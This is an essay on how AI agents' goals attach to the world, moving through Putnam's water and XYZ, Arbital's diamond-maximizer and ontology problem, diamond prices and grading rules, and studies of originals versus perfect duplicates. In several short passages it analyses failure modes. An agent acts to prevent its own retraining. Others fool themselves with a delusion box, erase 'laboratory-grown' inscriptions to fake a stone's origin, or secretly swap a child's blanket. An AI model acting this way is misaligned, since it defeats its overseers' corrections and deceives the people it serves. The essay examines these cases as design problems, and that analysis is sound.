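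The distinction still matters for what counts as success. Suppose the lake holds XYZ, the odds are 4 to 1 for H2O, and the agent pumps 10 litres. Its history scores 8 on *u*\*, but its tank contains no H2O, so it scores 0 on the world-directed goal. If someone then tells the agent what is in the tank, a world-directed agent learns that it failed, while an agent whose goal is *u*\* itself has only received some news after a good score. The two agents would also respond differently if engineers found that they had badly underestimated how common XYZ is. The world-directed agent would have a reason to adopt the new odds, while the other would have a reason to keep the old scores.

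The formula also leaves Putnam's question open. Suppose an agent wants H2O and thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that its lake holds H2O. If we swap H2O and XYZ throughout its utility function and its beliefs about the lake and what the bottled gases produce, we get an agent that wants XYZ and thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that its lake holds XYZ. Both agents have the same *u*\*, so they make the same choices. We could describe the Earth agent in the first way and the Twin agent in the second, as an externalist would, or describe both in the same way. Since the two descriptions give the same *u*\*, we need some other reason to choose between them, such as what filled the lakes during training.

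Recent formal work raises a related difficulty about records that stop. AIXI's prior includes programs that at some point produce no further observations, and nobody can filter them all out in advance. Theorists have often interpreted the probability these programs leave unassigned as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that treating it as ignorance of what comes next is just as natural. The interpretation can change what the agent should do. In an example adapted from theirs, a controller can pump 1 litre a day safely, or 2 litres a day with an even chance each day that its record ends before the water arrives. The first day's water counts half, and each later day's counts half as much as the day before.

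- Pumping safely is worth 1.
- If the end of the record means no more water, pumping hard is worth 2/3, so the controller should pump safely.
- If the end of the record means only that the controller can't tell what follows, Wyeth and Hutter's rule is to assume the worst. If the worst is 1 litre a day, pumping hard is worth 4/3, so the controller should pump hard.

A gauge's record might end because the plant has burned down, or because someone has cut the gauge's cable while the pump keeps working. A utility function over the world can score these outcomes differently, but one over observations must score them the same, because the record is identical. Its designer therefore has to decide in advance how likely each outcome is, or adopt a rule such as assuming the worst.

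### Finding water in a learned model

Mennen's proposal and Hibbard's both assume that someone can write down *U*, the function that scores states of the world. Engineers can do this easily when they also write the agent's model, as they can for a chess program. It is harder when the agent learns its own model, because the engineers have to define its goal before they know what the model will contain.

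Hibbard's solution gives the agent a specification, which might include descriptions and pictures, and a procedure for matching it to something in the model the agent learns. For a goal about a person's health, the agent would have to find that person in its model and then the part that represents their health. Hibbard accepts that the specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. The specification may also match several things, and the match may change as the agent learns more, most drastically if it revises its theory of physics.

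Suppose the specification is "the clear liquid in the tank". A model that predicts camera images might contain one variable for the liquid and another for the picture of the liquid. If the procedure selects the variable for the picture, the agent has an appearance goal and will use the delusion box, even though its designers followed Hibbard's method. In his switch example, the argument that the agent won't delude itself relied on the specification picking out the switch and not the display.

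Even a correct match between a reward function and an agent's model can fail later. Everitt and colleagues note that two models can store the same belief in different ways. One might represent 90 per cent confidence that the lake holds H2O as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If engineers retrain the model and the order changes, a reward function that reads the first number will start to reward the opposite belief. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues again propose having the agent plan as if its present model will stay in use. This removes the incentive, but the reward function will still reward the wrong belief after the order changes.

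H2O and XYZ pose a harder problem, because training a model only to predict observations does nothing to make it represent a difference that no observation could reveal. The Earth agent's instruments give the same readings for both liquids, so its model would probably contain one variable for the stuff in the lake and none for its chemistry. A specification of H2O could match only that variable, and the agent would count a tank of XYZ as a success. Engineers who wanted the agent to have a goal about H2O would do better to start by giving it an instrument that can tell the two liquids apart, and samples of both to learn from.

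## Diamonds by structure, look and origin

H2O and XYZ look the same but differ in structure. Diamonds can also differ in origin. A stone grown in a laboratory can have the same look and structure as a mined one, yet buyers pay several times as much for the mined stone. Researchers who have tried to define "diamond" for a machine have mostly ignored origin and concentrated on structure, which seems the easiest of the three to state exactly.

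### A machine that makes as much diamond as possible

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the diamond maximizer problem, which is to describe a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond if it ran on an unlimited computer. *Diamond maximizer* explains that diamond is a useful example because it seems to have a precise physical definition. Researchers can then set aside the complexity of human values and the limits of computers, and see what difficulties remain.

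The proposed definition counts carbon atoms that have covalent bonds (bonds made by sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, regardless of its number of neutrons. The score for a history of the universe is the total time its carbon atoms spend bonded this way, so a diamond that lasts 200 years counts twice as much as one of the same size that lasts 100.

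An agent with this goal gains nothing from imitations. It also gains nothing by mining, because a diamond in the ground scores as much as one in a ring. Atoms on the surface of a crystal have fewer than four carbon neighbours, so one large diamond scores slightly more than the same weight of diamond dust.

The definition covers a few things that aren't diamond. Each molecule of the gas neopentane has a central carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms, so a bottle of neopentane earns a small score. This is harmless, because the agent would score nearly five times as much by turning the same carbon into diamond. BC8, a form of carbon that physicists have predicted at very high pressures, is a bigger problem. Its atoms also have four carbon neighbours each, in a different arrangement, so it would score as well as diamond, atom for atom. Designers could exclude BC8 by specifying the arrangement,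 but only if they anticipated the problem.

### When the agent's physics changes

Defining diamonds by their structure relies on a particular theory of matter, which an agent may come to reject. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the now-closed AI alignment website Arbital, asks how an agent could find diamonds in a model of the world that its programmers didn't anticipate. An agent's ontology is the set of basic things that exist according to its model.

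In Arbital's main example, programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They modify AIXI, the ideal agent, so that it considers only universes made of classical atoms. Every model it can consider represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

The agent then observes results that call for nuclear and quantum physics. A person would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding". The agent can't do this, because all its hypotheses are about indivisible atoms. The simplest one that fits the new results is that a huge computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's camera. The agent would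 try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer, and it isn't clear what that would lead it to do.

Adding nuclear physics to the agent's hypotheses doesn't solve the problem if the utility function stays the same. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that nuclear physics is true. One plan will make a tonne of diamond if nuclear physics is true, and nothing otherwise. Another will make a gram if the world is a simulation run on classical atoms, and nothing otherwise. The first plan scores zero, because the utility function counts only indivisible carbon atoms and a world of nuclei contains none. The second has an expected score of a thousandth of a gram, so the agent chooses it.

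Putnam's account of "water" suggests why people don't behave like this agent. On that account, someone in 1900 who wanted diamonds wanted more of the stuff in the samples people called diamonds, and physicists later found out what that stuff was. The agent's goal is a description in terms of a false theory, so, like "phlogiston", it applies to nothing. Designers might do better to give the agent a goal about whatever the samples turn out to be.

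One of Arbital's proposals comes close to this. The agent would identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. It would need models that represent causes explicitly, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, in which arrows show how variables influence one another over time. But the best network might represent the world only by simulating some other program, and the diamonds would be hidden inside that program. A picture of a diamond also has several causes, including the light, the stone, and the geological pressure that formed it. Arbital also mentions a stranger danger, which it calls Christiano's hack. A distant superintelligence could run many simulations of the agent that the agent can't distinguish from its own situation, which would make the superintelligence the most probable cause of the pictures.

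Alternatively, as Hibbard proposed, a program could search the agent's model for anything that fits a description, such as an object made of three kinds of smaller things, six of each, and joined to four similar objects. The program could repeat the search whenever the model changed, but the designers would have to guess how carbon might appear in a model they hadn't seen.

If several things match, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which is right. But the agent first has to find its programmers in the new model, and it will fail if its definition says that programmers are made of carbon atoms and it now believes there are only quantum fields.

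The proposal closest to what people do is a map with several levels. The agent would keep a general idea of diamond as the hard, sparkly stuff and a separate account of what that stuff is made of. New physics would change only the account of what it is made of. Arbital reports that nobody had yet worked out how to do probability theory with such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

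Rebinding also raises questions of value. About one carbon atom in 90 is carbon-13, which has one more neutron than carbon-12. If the agent decided that only carbon-12 was carbon, about 95 per cent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would still count, and it would have a reason to rebuild every diamond from purified carbon. Nothing in physics determines whether it should. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person when we want to know how much we should care about chimpanzees.

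A comment on Arbital's page argues that the problem arises only because diamond is so easy to define. This tempts people to write the definition directly into the agent's model, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real goals. If a system instead learned from its observations what "programmer" means, it could use the same method to work out the word's meaning under a new physics. This seems right about goals written by hand, and language models strengthen the point because they learn "diamond" from people who wrote both before and after the discovery of the nucleus. But a system that learns from examples may pick up any feature the examples share, and jewellers sell stones that share some features of a mined diamond but not others.

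### Three stones and their prices

| Stone | Looks like a diamond | Carbon with diamond's structure | Came out of the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic zirconia | Yes, at a glance | No, it is zirconium oxide | No |
| Laboratory-grown diamond | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mined diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to Financial Express' *Why diamond prices crashed 51%?* (2026), the average one-carat mined diamond costs $3,898, down from $8,007 in 2021. IBTimes UK's *Natural Diamonds Hit Century Lows* (2026) gives about $4,200 for 2025 and $6,000 for 2021, which is a smaller fall.

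Grown stones are much cheaper than mined ones. *Lab-Grown Diamond Wholesale Prices Decline Further in 2025* (Singla, 2025) reported a wholesale price of $191 a carat for one-carat round stones. In early 2026, a three-carat grown stone of very high quality cost $126 a carat wholesale, according to the trade magazine JCK (2026). Shoppers pay more, but grown stones still sell for 70 to 85 per cent less than mined ones, according to The Indian Express' *Diamond prices fall to lowest levels this two decades*.

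The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising in the United States, used to define diamond as a natural mineral. Its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) dropped the word "natural", on the grounds that grown stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined diamonds "are also diamonds". The guides now define a diamond as a mineral of essentially pure carbon "crystallized in the isometric system", with a hardness of 10.

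National Jeweler's *A Quick Review of the FTC's Rules on Lab-Grown Diamonds* argues that people made too much of the new definition. Sellers still have to tell buyers clearly that a grown stone was not mined, and according to the article they still can't call it "real" or "genuine". The FTC defines diamond by structure but regulates the label partly by origin, because its test is whether the label would mislead a reasonable customer.

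The same guides define a pearl by its origin. It has to form in a mollusc without humans causing it "in any way". A cultured pearl is therefore not a pearl in the FTC's sense and must be labelled "cultured". An agent that learned from the guides that jewels are defined by what they are made of would classify diamonds correctly but would wrongly count cultured pearls as pearls.

The Gemological Institute of America (GIA), which developed the standard scales for a diamond's colour and clarity, has changed how it grades laboratory-grown stones more than once. According to JCK, it sorted them into broad categories from 2006 and gave them the same detailed grades as mined stones from 2020. In October 2025 it replaced those grades with two labels, "premium" and "standard". GIA (2025) explained that more than 95 per cent of grown stones fall into a very narrow range of colour and clarity, so the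 full scales no longer distinguish much between them. GIA also wanted to help buyers understand the difference in origin.

Other laboratories have made different choices. The International Gemological Institute said it would keep the traditional grades, according to Diamond World's *GIA to Replace 4Cs with Two-Tier Grading System for Lab-Grown Diamonds*. HRD Antwerp decided to stop certifying loose lab-grown stones in 2026. The Brussels Times' *World first* reports that HRD wanted to reduce confusion among customers and secure the future of natural diamonds, so its aims were commercial as well as scientific.

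### What three agents would make

Suppose one agent learned "diamond" from photographs, another from a chemistry text and a third from a price list. The chemistry text might explain, like the SERC (2006) teaching page, that each carbon atom in diamond has four neighbours arranged in a tetrahedron. Each agent can deliver a batch of one-carat stones, which can be mined diamonds, grown diamonds or cubic zirconia. The grown diamonds cost 80 per cent less than the mined ones, and we can assume that cubic zirconia costs $10 a stone.

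| Batch | Photographs: stones that look right | Chemistry: carats of diamond | Prices: total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mined diamond | 1 | 1 | $3,898 |
| 4 grown diamonds | 4 | 4 | about $3,120 |
| 50 cubic zirconias | 50 | 0 | $500 |

The photograph agent delivers the cubic zirconias, the chemistry agent delivers the grown diamonds, and the price agent delivers the mined one.

If the agents could make whatever they liked, the results would be less like jewellery. The photograph agent might find that glass was good enough, or that it could make photographs instead of stones. The chemistry agent would have no reason to cut its diamonds. Selling them simply as "diamonds" would go against the FTC's guides, which reserve the unqualified word for stones with at least 17 polished facets.

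The price agent can't make a mined diamond, because no one can change a stone's origin. It could dig for one, or it could alter the evidence of origin. GIA engraves the grown stones it grades with words such as "laboratory-grown" (Rapaport, *GIA Unveils New Lab-Grown Reports*), and the agent might polish the words off. It could also flood the market with grown stones, but that would tend to lower the price. Wholesale prices of grown stones have fallen 96 per cent since 2018, according to an index reported by JCK (2026).

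The price agent doesn't value origin for its own sake either. If it were offered six grown stones instead of four, it would choose them over the mined one. According to an earlier report in The Business of Fashion, the discount on grown stones had widened from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent in about five years. An agent trained on prices from the start of that period would have preferred two grown stones to one mined one. The two agents would have learned "diamond" by the same method but would trade differently because their training prices came from different years.

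A buyer who insists on a mined diamond has a goal that doesn't fit any of the four types used so far. Goals defined by appearance, role or kind would allow a lab-grown stone, and a goal about a particular stone would exclude every other mined one. Any mined diamond would satisfy her. Whether a stone satisfies her depends on the stone's past, whereas in Putnam's argument the thinker's past helps determine what she is thinking about. An internalist can agree that people want things with a certain past, as long as the idea of being mined can itself be narrow.

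### Origin, scarcity and status

Look and structure alone can't explain the price gap. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared prices for stones grouped by weight, colour and clarity, and found that mined diamonds consistently sold for more per carat. Buyers may be paying extra for origin, for scarcity, or to show that they can afford an expensive ring. Mined stones are scarcer because factories can always grow more lab-grown ones. Origin and scarcity go together in nearly every sale, much as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun.

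Grown stones were just as artificial when they sold at a 20 per cent discount as when they sold at 80 per cent, so a taste for natural origin can't by itself explain why the gap widened. It can still explain part of the gap. While grown stones were hard to make, sellers could charge nearly as much for them as for mined ones. It became clear how much extra some buyers would pay for a mined stone only after competition lowered the price of grown ones.

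Mined diamonds have lost value too, although their origin hasn't changed. The Indian Express reports that prices have fallen most in the middle of the market, while large, high-quality stones have held their value better because they are rare. That suggests much of a diamond's value comes from scarcity, though another explanation is that few buyers of the largest stones regard a lab-grown one as a substitute.

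Most American couples now seem to put size ahead of origin. IBTimes UK reports that 61 per cent of couples who married in 2025 chose a grown centre stone, according to a survey by the wedding company The Knot. These stones averaged about two carats, against 1.6 for mined ones. Distractify's *A Diamond Can Look Expensive Without Being Expensive* adds from the same survey that these couples spent $4,300 on average, compared with $7,000 for a mined diamond ring. Fortune (2024) reports that grown stones also appeal to some buyers partly because their origin seems more ethical, though it points out that most come from China or India, where electricity relies heavily on coal.

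Sellers also work to maintain the distinction between natural and lab-grown diamonds. In 2024 the diamond company De Beers decided to drop its lab-grown business, and its chief executive described the plan to Fortune (2024) as "differentiating natural diamonds from lab grown". Buyers' preference for natural diamonds is still a preference although advertising has encouraged it, but the price gap partly measures how effective the advertising is.

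To separate the motives, we would have to change one thing at a time. If miners discovered so many diamonds that a mined stone cost no more than a grown one, a buyer who cared about origin would be delighted, while one who cared about scarcity or status would look for something else. If a jeweller secretly sold a grown stone with a mined stone's certificate and nobody ever found out, a buyer who wanted to impress her friends would get what she wanted, but one who wanted a stone from the ground would not. We can't tell these two buyers apart by market prices, because both paid the same amount for the same certificate. Psychologists have tried to separate such motives by asking people about originals and perfect duplicates.

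## Originals and perfect duplicates

Market prices can't show exactly why some people prefer a mined diamond to a lab-grown one. Psychologists can study such motives more directly by describing a machine that makes perfect copies, or pretending to have one, and asking people to choose between the original and the copy.

### Essences of kinds and essences of individuals

Much of this research draws on psychological essentialism, the belief in hidden natures that Malt tested with tea and salt water. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony named it in a 1989 chapter. Their claim was about how people think, so it would stand even if biologists showed that tigers have no essence. Medin and Ortony added that people needn't know what the essence is. Someone's concept of a tiger can contain an "essence placeholder", an empty slot that she assumes experts could fill.

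In one study that Susan Gelman describes in *The Essential Child* (2003), she and Henry Wellman told four-year-olds about a newborn calf that went to live with pigs. Most of the children expected it to moo and have a straight tail when it grew up. They seemed to believe that something inside the calf would make it turn out like a cow wherever it lived.

If a category such as cows has an essence, every cow has it, and a perfect copy of a cow would have it too. People may also believe that each individual has its own essence, which makes her this cow rather than another one exactly like her. Surveys about whether XYZ is water test only the belief in category essences, because the people in those stories don't care which particular glass of the liquid they get.

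A perfect duplicate looks like the original, does whatever the original does and belongs to the same kind. An agent with an appearance goal, a role goal or a kind goal therefore has no reason to prefer the original. A person who still prefers it may have a particular goal, which only that object can satisfy, or a goal like the diamond buyer's, which any object with the right past can satisfy.

### The copying machine

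In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed children aged three to six a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, the machine was a conjuror's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped a matching object into it.

The children did not object to copies in general. The website Significant Objects (2010) reports that there were 43 children and that, when the machine copied an ordinary stretchy toy, they picked the duplicate 62 per cent of the time. Perhaps they found a toy from a machine more exciting.

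Hood and Bloom then offered to copy the blanket or soft toy that a child slept with every night. Women's Health Today's *The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (2017) reports that four of the 22 strongly attached children refused to let the machine copy their object, and 13 of the other 18 rejected the duplicate. The University of Bristol says a quarter refused, but four out of 22 is closer to a fifth. Nathalia Gjersoe, who helped run the studies, told the British Psychological Society that "the most common response was horror".

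One possible explanation is that the children didn't quite trust the machine. Suppose a child thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a copy will come out wrong and be worthless to her except for its novelty, which is worth 2 points whether or not the copy is good. If her stretchy toy is worth 10 points, the copy has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 2, which is 11, so she takes the copy. If her blanket is worth 100 points, the copy has an expected value of 92, so she keeps the blanket. Mild distrust is enough to produce both choices, without any belief in essences.

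A second study makes it less plausible that distrust is the full explanation. Hood and Bloom copied a metal goblet in front of six-year-olds and told them it was special either because it was made of silver or because it had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought the silver goblet and its copy were worth the same, but that the Queen's goblet was worth more than its copy. If they had distrusted the copying, they should have valued both copies less than the originals.

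The goblet doesn't settle the case of the blanket, though, because children often treat a soft toy as if it had feelings. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Hood and his colleagues showed children a live hamster and its apparent duplicate. The children were more likely to believe that the duplicate had the original's bodily features than that it had its memories. A child who thinks of her bear in the same way may expect the copy not to remember her. If she rejects the copy for that reason, she thinks it lacks one of the original's ordinary properties, so to her it isn't a perfect duplicate.

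The children's goals for the two objects may also differ in kind. Another goblet from the Queen's table would presumably have impressed them as much as the first, but nobody would expect a child to accept another child's blanket, however long the other child had slept with it.

### A celebrity's sweater

Adults pay for an object's past too. In 2024 a shirt that Babe Ruth wore in the 1932 World Series sold for $24.1 million (Chambers 2025, *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*). The price might reflect what the shirt reminds people of, what the next buyer will pay, or what psychologists call *contagion*, the belief that something of a person passes into an object by touch.

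To compare these explanations, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011), in *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, asked 245 people to name a living person who was very moral, very immoral or a mixture of the two. Some had to name a celebrity and others someone they knew. They then rated how much they would like to own that person's sweater, watch and gloves. The 217 people whose answers the researchers kept gave higher ratings to celebrities' possessions and to good people's possessions. Their estimates of market demand depended mainly on whether the owner was famous, while their wish to touch the owner or the object depended mainly on whether the owner was good.

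In a second experiment, 455 people thought of a celebrity they admired or despised, and rated how willing they would be to buy a sweater the celebrity had owned instead of an identical used one. Then they learned one more fact about the celebrity's sweater. Reading that it was one of the celebrity's favourites, rather than one that had never left its box, made them keener to buy it if they admired the celebrity and less keen if they despised the celebrity. Reading that demand was high made them keener in both cases.

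So resale value matters, but it can't explain why contact with a despised owner puts buyers off. It also can't fully explain any price, because it leaves open why the first buyer wanted the thing.

Newman and Bloom then studied real bids at three estate sales in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*. Final bids were higher for objects that people expected to have had more contact with a well-liked owner, such as John F. Kennedy. For the belongings of the fraudster Bernard Madoff, more expected contact went with lower bids, though Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* describes that trend as slight. Expected contact made no difference for items that sold for more than $10,000, which were mostly jewellery, perhaps because those buyers were thinking about resale.

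The laboratory findings need repeating. The first experiment had only about 36 people in each condition, and Chan, Jin and colleagues, in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, knew of no published direct replication. They plan to repeat the first two experiments with 1,200 Americans. They left out a third because it relied on priming, a technique whose results often fail to replicate. They will also ask participants how much they would like to meet the person by video call, to test whether the contact people want has to be physical. Chambers approved the plan in May 2025 for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before researchers collect the data.

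### Paintings, bones and moon rocks

People may care about the act of making an artwork as well as the artist's touch. Two canvases can match stroke for stroke even though one painter worked out the composition and the other copied it. In *Art and authenticity* (2012), Newman and Bloom ran five experiments with stories about an original and its duplicate. They varied the type of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate came to exist. The results suggested that people valued an original both as a unique creative performance and for its physical contact with the artist. Newman and Bloom traced the gap in value to people's everyday theories about art, which would explain why a copied table can still be a good table.

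*The Mind in the Object* proposes that people value human expression in material form. The studies varied whether an object was handmade or machine-made, and whether its symbols came from a person or from software. The proposed explanation held for symbolic objects but not for functional ones. Touch, scarcity and creative performance could not explain the results.

None of these explanations fits an object that nobody made. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) compared 241 online participants from the United States and India, and included two such objects. Each participant imagined that physicists had put one object into a duplicating machine: a famous artist's painting, a sweater that had belonged to Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. Participants estimated the market price of the original and the copy, and rated how much they would like to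 own each one and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the three answers into a score out of 100.

| Object | US: original | US: copy | India: original | India: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 70 | 57 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 60 | 49 |
| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 73 | 45 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 76 | 44 |

Americans marked every copy down heavily. Indian participants did the same for the bone and the rock, but they marked the copied painting down by only 13 points and the copied sweater by 11, a gap too small to rule out chance. The machine was the same in every story, so distrust of copying can't explain why they marked the bone down by 28 points and the sweater by only 11. The results for the bone and the rock show that an object's past can matter even when it involves no admired person, since the copied rock differs from the original only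 in not having come from the Moon.

Gjersoe and colleagues think the difference comes from how much each culture values unique individuals, and so the things connected with them. In case Indian participants had never heard of Kennedy or didn't care about American celebrities, they ran a follow-up with 609 new participants in which the sweater belonged to each person's favourite living celebrity. This time Indian participants did value the original sweater above the copy, but the gap was again larger among Americans.

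Weaker belief in contagion is an unlikely cause, because earlier research found that Indians were, if anything, more concerned about contamination than Americans. Still, online survey respondents in the two countries differ in many ways besides individualism, such as how often they come across auctions of celebrities' clothes. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the preference varies than of what causes the variation.

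### Do people need to believe in essences?

The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in *The Essentialist Aspect of Naive Theories* (2000) that children's answers about animals don't show a belief in essences. The answers about the calf follow from a simpler belief, that being a cow causes an animal to moo. A child can believe this without any view about what in the cow causes the mooing. Strevens pointed out that the essentialist explanation works only if children believe such causal laws, and that belief is enough to explain their answers without a belief in essences.

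Eight psychologists, including Medin and Gelman, replied the following year in *Why Essences Are Essential in the Psychology of Concepts*. One reason to side with them is that children have beliefs about what makes an animal a member of its kind, as well as about what follows from being one. Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered until it looked and smelled like a skunk, and the older children insisted that it was still a raccoon. They couldn't conclude this just from a law that connects being a raccoon with looking like one; they also need some idea of what the operation left unchanged. Strevens could answer that this idea may just be a belief that operations don't change an animal's kind.

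Strevens was writing about kinds, but his objection applies at least as well to individuals. The Queen owned the original goblet but not its copy. Someone who cares about this can prefer the original without believing that its metal has any hidden royal quality.

A reply to Bloom in Boston Review argues that history isn't enough. Its example is the last polystyrene cup Elvis Presley drank from, which becomes irreplaceable because, for many people, an object's identity seems to lie in some underlying property of the object. The best support for this comes from an experiment that Newman and Bloom added to their study of auctions. When a sweater was going to be sterilised before the buyer received it, people offered substantially less for it if it had belonged to a well-liked celebrity, and more if it had belonged to a disliked one. Sterilising a sweater doesn't change who wore it, so people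 seem to believe that the wearer left something behind that heat or chemicals can destroy.

Other results support the same conclusion. *Transforming Celebrity Objects* reports that a celebrity's rebuilt possession keeps its extra worth only if it consists of parts the celebrity touched. *Recently in the sister blog* (2016), on Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces an abstract describing five studies in which 169 children aged three to five and 97 college students tried to identify an object that someone owned. They looked for hidden and even invisible marks of its past, though the children didn't when the object looked different from the others.

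But a worn sweater contains its wearer's sweat and skin cells, and sterilising and washing it removes or destroys some of them. A buyer may want cloth with Kennedy's sweat in it, and that desire for matter with a certain past doesn't require belief in an essence. Such a belief is a better explanation where there is no residue at all. Chan and colleagues mention research in which people treated a piece of music as contaminated by its maker's intentions. Women's Health Today describes an experiment in which adults showed more stress when cutting up photographs of their childhood attachment objects than when cutting up one of an unfamiliar teddy, although a photograph contains no part of the toy. Association could also explain that result. There is strong evidence that people keep track of where things have been, but modest evidence that they believe in an individual essence.

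### Is it reasonable to prefer the original?

If people wanted originals only because they believed a dead president's goodness had soaked into the wool, their preference would be no more reasonable than the belief. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the preference without relying on any such belief. He contrasted two ways of caring about a valuable thing. Someone who cares only about the value in it will happily see it destroyed if something slightly better takes its place. Someone who cares about the thing itself thinks its existence is a reason to keep it, even if a better replacement is available.

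Imagine a gallery with 100 old paintings, each worth 10 on some scale of artistic merit, and a machine that can turn any of them into a new painting worth 11. A curator who wants as much value as possible will feed every painting into the machine. This raises the total from 1,000 to 1,100 but destroys the original collection. Cohen would say she has ignored a reason to keep the old paintings, though he thought a large enough improvement could outweigh it.

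Cohen also described *personal* value, which a thing has because of someone's relationship with it. His example was a pencil eraser that he had used for most of his career. It had lost its corners and turned a dingy colour, and he didn't want to exchange it for a new one, or even for one worn to exactly the same shape and colour. Hood and Bloom offered the children the second kind of exchange.

A sceptic can reply that nobody would notice the exchange. If a thief replaced the eraser with a perfect copy, Cohen's life would go on as before, so it is hard to see what he would have lost. The sceptic can add that attachment helps explain why people look after their things, but misfires when a perfect substitute is available, as a fear of heights does behind thick glass. Valuing the original painting might be a similar misfire, if people learned to value originals when copies were nearly always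 worse.

If a swap didn't matter because nobody would notice, secretly replacing a friend with a perfect copy wouldn't matter either. Most people think they would have lost something in that case, even if they never found out. A sceptic can point out that a friend, unlike an eraser, has interests of her own, so the replacement wrongs her, but that doesn't explain why someone who loved her would want *her* back. If it is reasonable to love one person and not just anyone with her qualities, caring about a particular thing can't be unreasonable merely because a duplicate has the same qualities. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* describes research in which people thought of works of art less as they think of most objects and more as they think of people.

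*The Vanity of Small Differences* takes a similar line on art, arguing that even if contagion effects come from magical thinking, they don't clearly lead people to wrong judgements. An original really did come from the artist's hand, whatever else people believe about it. A sceptic can still point to a limit in Cohen's defence. Suppose the thief swapped the eraser in its second year and Cohen used the copy for the next forty. If he valued the eraser for its years of use, he should now prefer the copy. It is reasonable to prefer an object because of a shared past, but a duplicate can acquire such a past too.

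### An agent that learns from these choices

Engineers sometimes train an agent on people's choices, so that it learns what they value. A standard method gives each option a score *u* and assumes that the probability of someone choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(*u*(B) − *u*(A)))

The agent adjusts the scores until its predictions match the choices. If it bases each score on what its sensors can detect in an object, a blanket and its perfect duplicate always get the same score, so it will predict an even split between them no matter how many choices it sees.

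Among the strongly attached children who let the machine copy their object, 13 out of 18 wanted the original back, so to match them the agent has to score the original 0.96 higher than the copy. Counting the four who refused the copying as choosing the original, which seems fair, raises the gap to 1.22. A feature that records only which object is the original would not be enough, because the children preferred the duplicate of the stretchy toy, and there the original has to score 0.49 lower. The agent needs a feature that connects the object, the child and the past, such as "this child has slept with this blanket for years". For the other objects, its features have to record who owned the goblet, where the moon rock came from, who wore the sweater, which parts of the cloth the wearer touched, and whether anyone has sterilised it since.

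An object's history usually leaves marks on it, so the agent could easily learn to look for the marks instead of the history. The blankets that children refuse to give up tend to be worn and faded. An agent trained only on real blankets might conclude that children like faded cloth, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to where the coin had always been. It would then accept a duplicate that had been faded in a factory. Training on choices between originals and perfect duplicates would correct this mistake, but such choices arise mostly in experiments and stories.

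What people know also affects what the agent learns from them. Chicago Booth describes a stall in New York that sold original paintings by the graffiti artist Banksy without saying who made them. After four hours, the vendor made his first sale, two canvases at $30 each. Each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. Passers-by could see everything about the paintings except their history. An agent that learned from the passers-by would value the canvases very differently from one that learned from bidders at an auction.

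Choices alone can't show whether someone wants the original or only wants to believe that she has it. A child who picks her own blanket has the original and also believes that she has it. An agent that learned only to preserve her belief would have no reason not to replace the blanket while she slept with a duplicate that was easier to wash. Adults can help the agent distinguish the two goals by answering questions about swaps that nobody would discover.

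An agent with the first goal has to keep track of the object. Suppose a household robot washes the blanket together with a perfect duplicate and loses track of which is which in the drier. Each now has a 50 per cent chance of being the child's, and examining the cloth won't change those odds. The robot could have prevented this by sewing a coloured thread into one corner of the child's blanket before the wash.
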